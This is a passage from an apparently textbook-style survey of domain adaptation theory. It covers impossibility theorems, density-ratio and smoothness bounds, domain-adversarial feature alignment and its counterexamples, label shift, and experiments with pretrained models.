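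The discrepancy approach assumes that the source and target domains are hard to distinguish using the hypothesis class, and that one classifier in the class does well on both. In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues proved that adding either assumption alone to covariate shift is not enough to guarantee successful adaptation.

### Alternating points

In their first example, points lie at equal distances along a line and belong alternately to the target and the source. Every source point has label 0, every target point has label 1, and the hypothesis class H consists of thresholds. This is essentially the example of even and odd numbers from the section on discrepancy bounds, except that neighbours now always have different labels, instead of nearly always having the same one.

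Covariate shift holds because a single labelling rule (1 on the target points, 0 on the source points) describes both domains. If each domain has N points, any interval contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other, so the HΔH-divergence is 2/N. To classify one more target point correctly, a threshold has to pass a source point and misclassify it. The joint error λ, which is the smallest possible sum of the source and target errors, is therefore 1 − 1/N.

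Ben-David and colleagues give the divergence as ξ and the joint error λ as 1 − ξ, where ξ is the distance between neighbouring points, but these values don't match their own definitions. For their drawing, which has six points per domain and ξ = 2/23 (about 0.087), the definitions give a divergence of 0.333 and a λ of 0.833. This doesn't affect the argument, because the divergence still goes to 0 and λ to 1 as the points get closer together.

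With N = 500 points per domain, the divergence is only 0.004, but a threshold that makes no mistakes on the source is wrong on at least 499 of the 500 target points. The discrepancy bound for such a threshold is 0 + 1/N + (1 − 1/N) = 1. The bound allows for this failure only because its last term, λ, is close to 1.

Formal overlap doesn't help much either. Ben-David and colleagues point out that every target point can have a tiny probability in the source without changing the outcome. If the target points together had a source probability of one in a billion, a learner with a million source examples would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing any of them. Enough data would reveal their labels, but no sample size fixed in advance is enough for every such source.

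### When reweighting helps and when it does harm

A second pair of examples concerns importance weighting. Source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], with label 1 below 0.85, label 0 from 0.85 to 0.95, and label 1 above 0.95. Target inputs are uniform on [0.95, 1]. Each threshold in this example predicts 1 below its cut-off and 0 above it.

Without weights, the best cut-off is 0.85, which misclassifies only the last 5% of the source. Importance weighting gives each of those misclassified examples a weight of 20 and all others a weight of 0. The examples with nonzero weight have label 1, so the cut-off moves to 1. Whether this is an improvement depends on the target labels.

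| Target labels | Joint error λ | Target error without weights | Target error with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| All 0 | 0.05 | 0% | 100% |

The discrepancy is 0.95 in both cases and the joint error is small in both, so neither quantity indicates which method to use.

As first stated, the second case violates covariate shift, because source inputs above 0.95 have label 1 and target inputs there have label 0, so the failure of importance weighting could be blamed on its false assumption. A later proof by Ben-David and colleagues avoids this by alternating source and target points above 0.95. The source points there all have label 1, and the target points can all have label 1 or all have label 0 without violating covariate shift. Density ratios are then useless, but a learner can still choose weights that minimise the discrepancy, as Mansour and colleagues proposed.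 Thresholds can hardly separate the alternating points, so nearly all the weight goes to the source points above 0.95, with the same two outcomes as before.

### Two targets that no learner can tell apart

The two theorems have almost the same form. For any ε > 0, there are a labelled source distribution and a distribution of target inputs such that, for every learner and every pair of sample sizes, some labelling rule satisfies the stated conditions but the learner's target error is at least 50% with probability at least 50%.

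- In the first theorem, the conditions are covariate shift and a joint error of at most ε.
- In the second, they are covariate shift and an HΔH-divergence of at most ε.

The first theorem covers thresholds and richer classes, such as linear boundaries through the origin. The second covers every class with finite VC dimension (a standard measure of richness) when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

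Both proofs use two labelling rules, g and g′, that agree on every source point and disagree on every target point. As in the mirror-image argument for learning with no assumption, the learner's data have the same distribution under both rules, and any classifier's target errors under g and g′ add up to 1. So for every possible sample, the learner's target error is at least 50% under g or under g′. The learner therefore fails on at least one of the two rules, with a target error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

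Here, though, both rules also satisfy the theorem's conditions. For the first theorem, g and g′ are the two repaired targets above, with the last stretch as short as necessary. For the second, source and target points alternate along the whole line, the source points are labeled 0, and the target points are labeled either all 1 or all 0.

The upper bound in the section on discrepancy shows that a small divergence and a small joint error together do suffice, and it doesn't assume covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant" in their setting. That conclusion shouldn't be taken much further, since covariate shift gives a guarantee on target A of the two-Gaussian example, where overlap holds, while the discrepancy bound is useless there.

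An obvious objection is that the constructions are unrealistic. Their labels alternate from one point to the next, whereas the risk of a disease can rise gradually with age. They also assume that the two domains share no inputs; if they did, the source labels would determine the target labels for those inputs. Ben-David and colleagues defend this second assumption as realistic. They argue that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the two samples will rarely share an input, and any target labels are then consistent with covariate shift.

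### What a bounded density ratio is worth

Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, finds it unsurprising that adaptation fails when the training sample misses large parts of the target. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, give a stronger negative result that poor source coverage cannot explain. In their problem, the source probability of every input is at least half its target probability. The learner knows this, and also knows that all target inputs have the same label, so one labelled target example would be enough to label them all.

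The source is uniform over N inputs, half with label 1 and half with label 0, and the target is uniform over one of the two halves. The learner does not know how the inputs are split and has to work out whether the target's label is 0 or 1. If a target input also appears among the labelled source examples, its label there is the label of the entire target. Without such a match, the data are equally compatible with both labels.

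Matches are scarce for the same reason that it takes a group of 23 people before two of them probably share a birthday. If there are N possible inputs, the source and target samples together need at least about √(0.69N) inputs to reach an error of 15% with 90% confidence. That is about 832 for a million possible inputs, and about 10¹¹⁸ for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, which have 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values.

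This problem is hard, although it should be easy by the measures in the section on covariate shift, since the density ratio never exceeds 2. The fast rates in that section rely on a smooth function, and the hidden halves have no structure. If the weights were known, the problem would be trivial, because any source example with weight 2 would reveal the answer. Urner concludes that the difficulty lies in estimating the density ratio, which most analyses of importance weighting treat as known.

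The source and target samples can differ in size. Each pair of one source example and one target input matches with probability 1/N. If N is a million, 2,236 inputs from each domain give five expected matches, and so do 10 labelled source examples with 500,000 unlabelled target inputs. Ben-David and Urner use the same idea in an algorithm that chooses which labelled source examples to keep based on the target inputs. If a known class separates the target labels with a margin, or if the set of possible inputs is finite, the number of labels needed doesn't grow with N. The unlabelled sample must still be large, and the total number of examples is close to the lower bound.

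Prior knowledge about the source is worth much more. Suppose the source probability of every input is at least C times its target probability. As Ben-David shows, covariate shift then implies

Rₜ(h) ≤ Rₛ(h) / C

because every mistake has at most 1/C times as much probability in the target. If C is 1/2 and the learner knows a class that contains a perfect classifier for the source, it can train until the source error is 1%, and the target error is then at most 2%. This takes no target data at all. With noisy labels the inequality loses its value: a source error of 15.9% and a C of 0.1 give a bound of 159%.

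### Smooth labelling rules

If nearby inputs tend to have the same label, a source example is evidence about the labels of nearby target inputs, even those the source never produced. The simplest version of this assumption is that the probability of label 1 changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the input determines the label, this probability is always 0 or 1, so inputs with different labels must be at least 1/L apart.

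This smoothness assumption replaces the number of possible inputs in the lower bound with (L+1)^d, where d is the number of input variables, each between 0 and 1. If L is 9, ten variables require at least 83,000 examples in the worst case, and twenty require more than 8 billion. Smoothness makes learning possible with continuous inputs, but the number of examples needed in the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

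A strict limit on the slope is unrealistic for most data because it requires a clear gap between the classes wherever labels are certain. Urner, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David relaxed it by allowing exceptions. Let φ(L) be the probability of drawing an input whose label probability differs from that of some other input by more than L times the distance between the two inputs. If φ(L) falls quickly as L rises, the boundaries between classes mostly run through regions with few inputs.

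Under this condition, Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner proved an upper bound for a very simple method, which gives each target input the label of the nearest source example. With m source examples, its expected target error is at most

2R\* + φ(L) + 4L√d / (C · m^(1/(d+1)))

for any L, where R\* is the lowest error that any classifier can reach on the target. The factor of 2 arises because the method copies a single, possibly noisy label. C is again the smallest ratio of source to target probability, but this time over boxes instead of single inputs. The source has to reach every neighbourhood that the target reaches, not every point.

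Suppose the labels contain no noise, classes are at least 0.1 apart (so L is 10 and φ is 0), and C is 1/2. With one input variable, the bound falls to 10% at 640,000 source examples. With two, reaching 10% takes about 1.4 billion. With d input variables, halving C multiplies the required sample by 2^(d+1). These are worst-case guarantees, and nearest-neighbour methods often need far fewer examples, but the exponent shows that proximity becomes much harder to rely on as the number of variables grows.

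The method can also replace importance weighting when the final classifier must be simple. The learner uses nearest neighbours to label a large sample of target inputs, then trains the simple classifier on that sample. Ben-David shows that some of these problems cannot be solved without target inputs, even when the density ratio is bounded, because the best simple classifier depends on how the target inputs are distributed.

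In the example with alternating points, the source covers the target at any scale wider than the gaps, but the smoothness assumption fails. The nearest-neighbour method would label every target point correctly if each had the same label as its neighbours.

### Averaging over plausible targets

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object to judging a learner by its worst case, because that case may be very rare. They assume covariate shift and give the learner a prior probability for every combination of source, target and labelling rule. The data rule out some combinations and change the probabilities of others. The best possible learner then predicts the most probable label at each target input.

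Suppose this learner is given the alternating points and its prior assigns g and g′ equal probability. Both rules fit the data, so it errs half the time on average, as in the impossibility theorem. If the prior instead gives a 99% chance that target points have the same label as their source neighbours, its expected error is 1%. Dong and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty about target labels by its entropy, which is 1 bit in the first case and 0.08 bits in the second. They prove that this entropy limits how low any learner's error can be.

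This fairly describes why adaptation often works despite the theorems. It doesn't get around the missing information, though, because the 99% comes from the prior, and neither source labels nor target inputs can correct the prior if it is wrong.

### Is concept shift defined where the source has no data?

So far we have said that covariate shift holds on the alternating points. Chen and Xia (2026) argue in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that such a statement has no definite meaning. The source distribution determines pₛ(y|x) only where it has inputs, so pₛ(y|x) can take any value at a target point with zero source probability without changing the source distribution.

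A natural measure of concept shift is the average difference between pₛ(1|x) and pₜ(1|x) over target inputs. On the alternating points, we can extend the source rule by setting it to 1 at every target point, which makes the concept shift 0, or to 0 at every target point, which makes it 1. Even unlimited labelled data from both domains would give no reason to prefer either choice.

This matters for bounds that contain such a term, such as the 2019 bound by Zhao and colleagues with which Chen and Xia compare their work. That bound adds the source error, a divergence and the concept shift. A classifier that always predicts 0 has a target error of 100%, but with the first extension its bound would be close to zero, so the bound cannot hold for every extension. It holds if the labelling functions belong to H, a condition that the first extension violates.

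Chen and Xia's replacement compares labels at pairs of nearby inputs instead of at the same input. It first matches the source inputs to the target inputs by optimal transport, which makes the average distance within pairs as small as possible. A small penalty on the entropy of the matching makes the solution unique. The average distance, including the penalty, is the covariate shift, S_cov. The average difference in label probabilities within the pairs is the new concept shift, S_con. For two classes and the absolute loss |y − h(x)|, the bound is

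Rₜ(h) ≤ Rₛ(h) + K · S_cov + S_con

where K is the steepest slope of the model's output. The reasoning is short: within a pair, the two losses can differ only because the labels differ or because the model's outputs differ, and the outputs differ by at most K times the distance.

On the alternating points, every source label is 0 and every target label is 1, so S_con is 1 however the points are matched. For a model that always outputs 0, K is zero and the bound is 1, which equals the true error. If the target labels are 0 instead, S_con and the bound are both 0. The new definition distinguishes these two targets, which the old one could not.

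Matching also changes what concept shift means. Target A of the two-Gaussian example has the same labelling rule as the source at every input, but its inputs lie further to the right. Matching pairs each source input with a target input to its right, where class 1 is more likely. With a negligible entropy penalty, S_con is the difference between the two shares of class 1, 0.932 − 0.5 = 0.432, even though the labelling rule has not changed. S_cov is 2, and a model that outputs the true probabilities has K = 1/2, so the bound exceeds 1.4 before we add the source error.

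Computing S_con also requires target labels, so the method can explain a failure but not predict one in the standard setting. When labels are noisy, the estimate tends to be too high, because two neighbours can have different labels by chance. Chen and Xia applied the method to a contest on predicting the heat stability of enzymes, with 60 enzyme families as the source and each of 120 others as a target. Their estimated bounds followed the test errors fairly closely, and they attributed the poor transfer mainly to concept shift between families.

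### How each assumption extrapolates

The covariate shift assumption alone does not determine the labels of target inputs that the source does not cover. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives two conditions, either of which can solve this problem. One is overlap, meaning that the source covers the target inputs, and the other is a known parametric form for the labelling rule.

In the two-hospital example, suppose the risk is 5% at age 40 and 10% at age 50. The covariate shift assumption alone allows any risk at age 80. If we also assume that the risk changes by at most one percentage point a year, the risk at 80 must lie between 0% and 40%. A parametric form gives a single number, but that number depends heavily on the form chosen.

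| Assumed form | Risk at 45 | Risk at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk rises by 5 points per decade | 7.5% | 25% |
| Log-odds rise linearly with age | 7.1% | 51% |
| Risk doubles every decade | 7.1% | 80% |

The last two forms differ by only 0.03 percentage points at age 45, so the hospital would need an enormous number of patients in their forties to tell them apart.

The small-discrepancy assumption can work for the narrow gaps between even and odd numbers, but not for the gap between the two hospitals. A threshold on age separates their patients perfectly, so the discrepancy is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Discrepancy is also a poor measure of coverage, since it was large on target A, where overlap holds, and tiny on the alternating points, where overlap fails. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* proposes a divergence that penalises only regions where the source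 density is below a chosen level and the target density is at or above that level. In its illustration, this divergence is 0 for a fully covered target and 0.33 for a partly uncovered one, while a common kernel-based distance is larger for the covered target.

Under parametric shift, a location shift can give probability to ages that the source lacks, which an exponential tilt cannot do. If both hospitals' patients are spread evenly over their ten-year age ranges, subtracting 35 years from the target patients' ages makes the two distributions match, but it assigns every 80-year-old the risk of a 45-year-old.

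## Making the domains look alike with learned features

Subtracting 35 years from the target patients' ages made the two hospitals look alike. Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, automates the search for such transformations. It learns features that have nearly the same distribution in both domains, in the hope that a classifier that works on source features will also work on target features. Researchers still use the method with large pretrained models. For example, *Unsupervised Adaptation of 3D CT Foundation Models for 3D CBCT Segmentation* (2026) applies it to models that outline anatomy in CT scans.

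### How the training works

The procedure uses three networks, as Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang explain in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021). An encoder φ turns an input x into features z = φ(x). A classifier f predicts the label from z. A discriminator predicts from z whether x came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the discriminator to lower its own loss, and adjusts φ and f to lower

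source label loss − α · discriminator loss

where α sets how much the alignment counts. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's objective improves when the discriminator does worse. A gradient reversal layer between the two makes this easy to implement. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −α on the way back, so a single backward pass improves the discriminator and changes the encoder in the opposite direction. Only the source examples need labels.

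The discriminator has the same job as the domain classifier that estimates the discrepancy. Once φ is fixed, the discrepancy bound applies to the features:

Rₜ(f∘φ) ≤ Rₛ(f∘φ) + discrepancy of the features + λ_φ

Here f∘φ is the classifier f applied to the features, and λ_φ is the lowest joint error any such classifier can reach. Training lowers the first two terms of the bound. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* proves that, compared with the class of all possible networks f∘φ, fixing φ can never raise the discrepancy or lower the joint error. Fixing φ leaves fewer classifiers, so the discrepancy is a maximum over fewer pairs and λ_φ is a minimum over fewer candidates. Training can therefore appear to tighten the bound while raising λ_φ, the only term that nobody can compute without target labels.

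In the extreme case, an encoder maps every input to the same number. The domains then match perfectly, but if the two classes are equally common in each domain, every classifier has an error of 50% in both, so λ_φ is 1. The source label loss rules out this encoder, but not every bad alignment.

### Two perfect alignments, one of them useless

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple counterexample. Source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0), with label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2), with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either domain.

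Now suppose the encoder adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs. Both domains become uniform on (0, 1), so no discriminator can tell them apart. But the source now has label 1 above 1/2 and the target has label 1 below 1/2. Any prediction at any z is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so

Rₛ + Rₜ = 1

for every classifier. The one that fits the source perfectly is wrong on the whole target. The joint error was 0 before the encoding (if H contains intervals) and is 1 after it.

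A different encoder meets the training objective equally well. It adds 1 to source inputs as before, but sends a target input x to 2 − x. The target is again uniform on (0, 1), but label 1 now lies above 1/2 in both domains, so one threshold classifies everything correctly. Both encoders allow zero source error and have zero discrepancy. Unlabelled target data give no basis for choosing between them, so which one is learned depends on the network's architecture and the details of training.

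Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, give an exact formula that splits the target risk of the best source predictor into the source risk, a term for the change in the distribution of the features, and a term for the change in the label probabilities given the features. Alignment removes the second term but does not control the third, and the third accounts for all of the error in the counterexample.

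Alignment can still work very well without overlap. A standard test trains on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and uses MNIST-M, which places the same digits on colour photographs, as the target. The source contains no colour images, so the domains do not overlap. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* cites earlier results of over 55% accuracy from source data alone, over 80% with unlabelled target images, and over 95% with target labels. Wu, Guo and colleagues attribute the success to perfect alignment also aligning the labels in this task. This is plausible because an encoder that discards the backgrounds leaves the same digits in both domains, but we can say so only because we know how the dataset was made.

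### Information that the encoder discards

The counterexample starts as a case of covariate shift, because a single rule labels both domains. It stops being one after the encoding, because the inputs −0.3 and 1.7 have different labels but both become 0.7. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* builds this loss of information into a bound for covariate shift. If the loss is at most 1, the bound is

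Rₜ(f∘φ) ≤ weighted source risk + lack of support + η

The first term uses importance weights wherever the source density of the features is high enough. The second penalises target features that the source rarely produces. The last term, η, is the classifier's average loss on target features under the target's label probabilities, minus its average loss on the same features under the source's. A learner can estimate the first two terms but not η. For the classifier that fits the source in the counterexample, the first term is 0 and η is 1.

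If the encoder is invertible, η is zero. But an invertible encoder cannot create overlap where there was none. If it rescales age so that 80 maps to 45, for example, it must map 45 to some other value. To make such domains overlap, the encoder has to discard information, and only target labels can show whether that information mattered.

A second example in the same paper shows that a bad encoder can be impossible to detect from the available data. Source inputs fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters of a square, and target inputs fill the other two. Every point in the upper half has label 1. Suppose the encoder can keep only one coordinate. Each coordinate has the same distribution in both domains, and each predicts the source labels perfectly, because the upper source points are all on the left and the lower ones are all on the right. Keeping the vertical position gives a target error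 of 0%, while keeping the horizontal position gives 100%.

The paper suggests penalizing features from which a decoder cannot reconstruct the input, on the conjecture that η tends to be larger for less invertible encoders. However, this penalty can miss the problem if each domain has its own decoder. In the first counterexample, the encoding is one-to-one within each domain and loses only the information about which domain an input came from, so separate decoders would reconstruct every input perfectly.

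Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang wrote in 2021 that they knew of no clear evidence on how much non-invertible features raise the joint error in practice. They then assumed that it stays small.

### When the class shares differ

In both examples so far, the classes are equally common in the two domains, and a good alignment exists alongside the bad one. When the class shares differ, every perfect alignment causes errors. Zhao and colleagues proved that

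Rₛ + Rₜ ≥ ½ (J_y − J_z)²

whenever J_y is at least J_z. J_y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the class shares of the two domains, and J_z is the same distance between their feature distributions. To compute it, take the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits from each distribution to the average of the two, average those two numbers and take the square root. The result lies between 0 and 1.

The proof uses two facts. Predictions depend only on the features, so the two domains' predicted class shares cannot be further apart than their feature distributions. Within each domain, the distance between predicted and true class shares is at most the square root of the error. Using a separate encoder for each domain doesn't help, because the same proof applies.

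With 50% positives in the source and 90% in the target, J_y is 0.383. If the features match perfectly across the two domains, J_z is 0 and the source and target errors sum to at least 0.073.

Their proof already contains the key step for a much stronger bound in the two-class case. If the features match perfectly, the classifier predicts class 1 at the same rate q in both domains. The source error is then at least |q − 0.5| and the target error at least |q − 0.9|, so they sum to at least 0.4, and a classifier with zero source error has a target error of at least 40%. If the match is imperfect, but the probability of any set of feature values differs by at most δ between the domains, the sum is still at least 0.4 − δ.

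Target B of the two-Gaussian example has these class shares. Without adaptation, the source rule misclassifies 15.9% of inputs in each domain, and the two error rates sum to about 0.317. Perfect alignment would therefore give a higher summed error than using the original inputs, whatever features the encoder learned.

Zhao and colleagues then looked for this effect in training runs on three digit collections, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which contain each digit in different proportions. They reduced all images to 16 by 16 grey pixels and trained a small network with the original domain-adversarial method. In all four transfers, target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than 10 iterations, and then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. They also ran the transfer from MNIST to USPS after removing 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, and a version with only zeros and ones after removing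 70% of the MNIST zeros. The decline was stronger in these runs, which they averaged over five random seeds.

The theory predicts this, although the experiments had no comparison with equal class shares, and other problems with long adversarial training could also contribute. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* varied the mismatch more directly. In one experiment, the source was all of MNIST and the target was MNIST without some of its digits. A model trained only on the source should do well here, because the source covers everything in the target. Domain-adversarial training did steadily worse as more digits were removed. With MNIST-M as the target, domain-adversarial training helped when the mismatch was small, but as the mismatch grew it eventually did no better than source-only training.

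In the same experiment, a new classifier trained on the learned features with target labels was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on the target. So the encoder had kept the information about the digits, but the source classifier was using it incorrectly.

A learner could avoid the decline by stopping at the peak, but finding the peak requires target labels, and so does choosing α. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier benchmarks found deep adaptation methods do much worse when researchers tune them without target labels.

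### An upper bound without λ

Zhao and colleagues also proposed an upper bound that replaces the joint error with a more interpretable term. Let fₛ and fₜ be the labelling functions of the two domains. Then

Rₜ(h) ≤ Rₛ(h) + disc + min(Eₛ|fₛ − fₜ|, Eₜ|fₛ − fₜ|)

where disc is the discrepancy and the last term is the average difference between the labelling functions, on source or target inputs, whichever is smaller. They conclude that under covariate shift, where this term is zero, it is enough to match the inputs and fit the source.

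The alternating points from the previous section are a counterexample to this, since the bound there is close to zero for a classifier that mislabels every target point.

The error is in a condition that the theorem leaves out. The first half of the proof has two steps:

1. Rₜ(h) = Eₜ|h − fₜ| ≤ Eₛ|h − fₜ| + disc
2. Eₛ|h − fₜ| ≤ Rₛ(h) + Eₛ|fₛ − fₜ|

The first step applies the definition of the discrepancy to h and fₜ, which requires fₜ to be in H because the discrepancy only covers pairs in H. The second step is the triangle inequality, which always holds. The other half of the proof applies the discrepancy to h and fₛ, so the bound with the minimum needs both labelling functions to be in H. An alternating rule is not a threshold, so it is not in H. Adding it to H would repair the proof, but the discrepancy would then be 1, because the alternating rule and the constant 0 disagree on every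 target point and on no source point.

This condition also removes the bound's advantage over the original, because whenever the proof is valid, λ is no larger than the term that replaces it. If fₛ is in H, λ is at most the joint error of fₛ, which is Eₜ|fₛ − fₜ| because fₛ makes no source errors. The same argument with fₜ shows that λ is at most Eₛ|fₛ − fₜ|.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which they find their bound tighter, although the two bounds are equal there. The example uses the original inputs of the counterexample and a class of classifiers that predict 0 inside one interval and 1 everywhere else. They put λ at 1 and their own term at 1/2. But a classifier that predicts 0 from −1 to −1/2 has no source errors and a target error of 1/2, and no classifier in the class has a smaller sum of the two errors, so λ is also 1/2. The new term is still useful for interpretation because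 it makes explicit that alignment needs labelling functions that agree.

### Aligning each class separately

The lower bound applies to methods that match the overall distribution of the features. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, propose matching it within each class. Generalised label shift holds if

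pₛ(φ(x) | y) = pₜ(φ(x) | y) for every class y

With φ(x) = x, this is ordinary label shift. The general version allows the inputs of a class to look completely different in the two domains, as long as their features have the same distribution. For example, a digit's outline could have the same distribution in two collections made with different pens and scanners.

The two kinds of alignment conflict. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that if the class shares differ, no encoder can match both the overall distribution and the distribution within each class, provided the class distributions are linearly independent. With two classes and shares of 50% and 90%, the reason is easy to see. If the features match within each class, the overall densities at z differ by

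0.4 · [p(z | y=1) − p(z | y=0)]

which is zero everywhere only if the features do not distinguish the classes at all.

Under generalised label shift, a classifier's error rate within each class is the same in both domains. Its source and target errors therefore sum to at most twice its highest error rate in any source class, which the learner can estimate. Matching the classes is difficult without target labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate class weights from the confusion matrix, as in ordinary label shift, but require the weights to be nonnegative and the implied class shares to sum to 1. They then align the weighted source features with the target features. On target B, the correct weights of 1.8 and 0.2 already make the source inputs match the target's, so the encoder doesn't need to change them. In their experiments, the weighted versions of three alignment methods outperformed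 the originals, especially when the class shares differed greatly between domains.

However, matching the weighted features is necessary but not sufficient for generalised label shift. One of their theorems makes it sufficient by assuming that the feature space can be divided into one region per class, with each class falling in its own region in both domains. The counterexample violates this assumption, since class 1 is above 1/2 in the source and below it in the target. The method would give no sign of the problem, because the classes are equally common in both domains, the estimated weights are all 1, and the weighted features match perfectly.

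More labelled sources can reveal such reversals. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, look for features whose distribution within each class is the same across several labelled sources and the target. They call a feature label-flipping if its correlation with a class has opposite signs in the source and the target, as horizontal position does in the square. If a second labelled source filled all four quarters of the square, the learner could detect that the horizontal positions of class 1 differ between the two sources but its heights do not.

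The authors put these invariant components to three uses:

- They estimate the target's class shares from them and reweight the source, which handles some problems where both the inputs within a class and the class shares change.
- They use them to detect failures of other methods. If an invariant classifier errs on 10% of target inputs and an aligned network disagrees with it on 60%, the aligned network must err on at least 50%.
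- They align other features jointly with them. In the square, height and horizontal position have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target, so a discriminator that sees both can tell the domains apart, although neither coordinate alone would allow it.

Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that the joint method makes label flipping less likely under certain causal models. But the target may still differ in a way that no source did. Requiring invariance across many sources can also discard features that would have helped on the target, and Wu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that methods that use only invariant components often don't perform best.

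### Alignment with pretrained models

Most of these experiments trained small networks from scratch. A model pretrained on a very large collection may already represent both domains well, so alignment may improve accuracy less. *PAS* (2026), a paper on predicting target accuracy before adaptation, cites a 2022 finding that the best pretraining outperformed the best adaptation methods, even without target data. In *Consistent Assistant Domains Transformer for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (2025), replacing an older image network with either of two transformers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points before adaptation. Adaptation then raised one transformer's accuracy from 73.6% to 81.7% on an image benchmark, but that method works without the source data and does not use adversarial alignment.

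*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (October 2026) supports the same conclusion. It combines adversarial alignment with contrastive learning, which pulls the features of related examples together. The method's advantage was greatest when the network was trained from scratch, but a standard vision transformer outscored it in the tests with pretrained weights and a single source domain.

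In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on top of each of several frozen text models to classify restaurant and product reviews as positive or negative, then applied it to movie reviews and financial news. On movie reviews, no form of adaptation helped, and each model's results were within 0.006 of each other. On financial news, the effect depended on the model. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the two classes, where 1 is perfect. Qwen3 is a family of general-purpose models, and FinBERT has additional pretraining on financial text.

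| Training | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.902 |
| Adversarial alignment | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.796 |
| Kernel-based alignment | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.923 |
| Both kinds of alignment | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive learning on source labels | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.978 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that alignment helps when the pretrained model lacks coverage of the target and can do harm when it already represents the target well. The evidence is thin, as they acknowledge. The financial test set had only 93 examples, so FinBERT's drop under adversarial alignment comes from about ten examples, and most of the scores come from a single run. The largest Qwen3 model scored 0.944 with all the adaptation losses after first being adapted to movie reviews, but averaged 0.428 when training started directly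 on financial news.

A pretrained model can also serve as a fixed reference for the alignment. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) trains a detector for street scenes so that its features for each image resemble those of DINOv2, a large vision model, for the same image. The method does this separately for source and target images, without having to match one domain to the other, and it improved class separation in both. Because each target image has its own reference features, a correct alignment and its mirror image no longer satisfy the training objective equally well, unless the pretrained features already confuse the classes.

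## What unlabelled target data can and cannot check

Even without feature learning, an alignment and its mirror image can fit the same target inputs. The simplest case is target D of the two-Gaussian example, which swaps the two classes, N(1,1) and N(−1,1). Its inputs therefore have the same distribution as the source inputs, and the divergence is 0.

The source rule predicts class 1 for inputs above 0 and class 0 for inputs below 0. In target D, 84.1% of class 1 inputs fall below 0 and 84.1% of class 0 inputs fall above 0, so the rule misclassifies 84.1% of inputs. The joint error λ is 1, for the reason given in the section on discrepancy bounds.

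The parametric models do not help, because they contain the swap. The location-scale model produces it by moving class 1 down by 2 and class 0 up by 2. The exponential tilt with T(x) = x produces it too, since the density ratios are

class 1: N(−1,1) / N(1,1) = e^(−2x)

class 0: N(1,1) / N(−1,1) = e^(2x)

With these weights, the modelled density of target inputs is

pₛ(x) · [pₛ(1|x) e^(−2x) + pₛ(0|x) e^(2x)]

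The two terms in the brackets equal pₛ(0|x) and pₛ(1|x), so they sum to 1. Swapping the classes and leaving them unchanged therefore both fit the target inputs perfectly. Maity and colleagues show that the problem grows with the number of classes. If every class is normally distributed with the same spread, any reassignment of the classes gives the same input distribution, because the intercepts can adjust for differences in class shares. With ten classes, there are 3,628,800 perfect fits, and only one is correct.

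### Which assumptions the inputs can refute

Given overlap, unlabelled target inputs cannot contradict covariate shift, because any labelling rule, including the source rule, is compatible with every input distribution. On target C, where the instrument reads too high, a learner who assumes covariate shift would estimate the source rule's error at about 14%, when it is actually 26.1%. More target inputs would only make this wrong estimate more precise.

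Label shift is easier to test with unlabelled target data. *Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) formalises it as an independence condition: given an example's label, its input gives no further information about which domain it came from. Checking this condition directly requires target labels, but it implies that the target input distribution is a mixture of the source classes' input distributions.

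In the two-Gaussian example, x² averages 2 within each source class (a variance of 1 plus a squared mean of 1), so it averages 2 in every mixture of the two. The average is also 2 on target B, where label shift holds, but it is 5 on target A and 3 on target C. With 100 target inputs, the standard error under label shift is about 0.24, so an average near 3 would stand out. The same check detects the new disease from the section on parametric shift, which raises the average to 3.6. The confusion matrix did not reveal the disease because it gave one equation for one unknown, and the solution, 65%, was plausible.

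Target D also averages 2. It passes this test and any other test of its inputs, although label shift is false there.

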